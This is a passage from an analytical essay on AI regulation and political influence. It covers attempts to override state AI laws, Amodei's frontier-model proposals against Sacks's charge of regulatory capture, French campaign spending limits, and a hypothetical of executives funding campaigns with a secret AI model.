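In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Supporters tried again that autumn and failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal those laws by order. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding them.

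Supporters of overriding state AI rules reasonably argue that a national market may need a national law, because a developer cannot easily train a different model for each state and a start-up may struggle to follow fifty sets of rules that Google's lawyers could manage. Opponents reply that Congress has not written that law. They argue that removing the state rules first would leave developers with few binding duties and the industry with little reason to support a federal replacement.

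By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a federal override of state AI laws would look much like capture if it put nothing in their place, but might not if it came with strong federal rules. Donors who put $75 million into Leading the Future have not obtained the law they want, which shows the limits of the industry's influence so far. But they may not need to win in Congress, because a legislator in a smaller state who expects a federal override or an expensive primary may never introduce a bill.

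### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation for the developers of the most advanced models. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

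Sacks's charge rests on a familiar pattern in which a leading company asks for rules that its smaller rivals can't afford. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action promotes safeguards of this kind, along with tighter chip controls that would hold back the company's Chinese competitors.

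Amodei can answer that the rules would also apply to Anthropic, and that they target the few developers able to build the most dangerous models. The waiting period would set back the leading developer most, because it would delay the strongest model and rivals could use the time to catch up. A company that only wanted to keep its lead would be unlikely to ask for that. A rule is also not necessarily bad because a company benefits from it, since an airline with good maintenance benefits from safety inspections.

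The charge of regulatory capture is therefore stronger against the plan's testing and reporting duties, which could entrench the largest companies unless the law exempts smaller ones. It is weaker against the waiting period and the power to block training, which would mainly restrain the leading companies. Even under a well-written law, the government could lose its independence if its evaluators came from Anthropic and OpenAI and hoped to return there. Sacks's objection also applies to his own side, because venture capitalists with AI investments profit from having no rules.

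### France's spending limits

French campaign finance law is stricter than American law. A person may give a candidate at most €4,600 for an election, and companies may give nothing. A presidential candidate who reaches the second round may spend up to about €22.5 million in total, roughly what Andreessen alone gave Leading the Future. Paid political advertising on television is illegal, and outside groups cannot lawfully run an American-style independent campaign.

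Spending limits still depend on enforcement after the vote. Nicolas Sarkozy's campaign spent nearly twice the legal maximum in 2012. A court convicted him of illegal campaign financing in 2021, and France's highest criminal court rejected his final appeal in November 2025, more than 13 years after the election. Sarkozy had lost, but a winner could have served two full terms by then.

Limits on campaign spending also don't cover other kinds of influence, such as lobbying and the hiring of former officials as advisers. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to and shareholder in the AI company Mistral. In late 2023, while Mistral was lobbying against strict rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, the French government pressed for self-regulation. France may have acted only to protect a promising national company, and the final Act did include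 binding rules.

### Loosening the other rules

Political influence affects every other legal constraint, because lawmakers set the penalty F and appoint many of the people who determine p and q, the chances of discovery and enforcement. California's legislature, for example, cut SB 53's maximum fine by 90%. Officials can sometimes loosen a rule without the legislature, as the Treasury did when it exempted nearly all companies from the ownership register. An actor who wants one exemption may therefore gain more from access to a single official than from winning ten seats in Congress.

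Suppose the four executives have earned $200 million by trading lawfully on their model's forecasts. They may spend all of it on independent campaigns without anyone's permission, and they may use the model to choose districts and write advertisements. Their company could not legally give a candidate free use of the model, since that would be a corporate gift, but it could generally give a super PAC the same help unless it was a federal contractor. The super PAC would have to report the gift's market value, but nobody sells an unreleased model, so the public might learn very little from the figure.

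The 2026 elections give some reason to doubt that the executives would succeed, because voters can punish candidates for their donors, as Andrews's campaign in South Carolina encouraged them to do. But voters first have to know what the donors want. Leading the Future was widely known to represent AI investors, whereas four people with a trading fortune and a secret model would look like any other rich donors.
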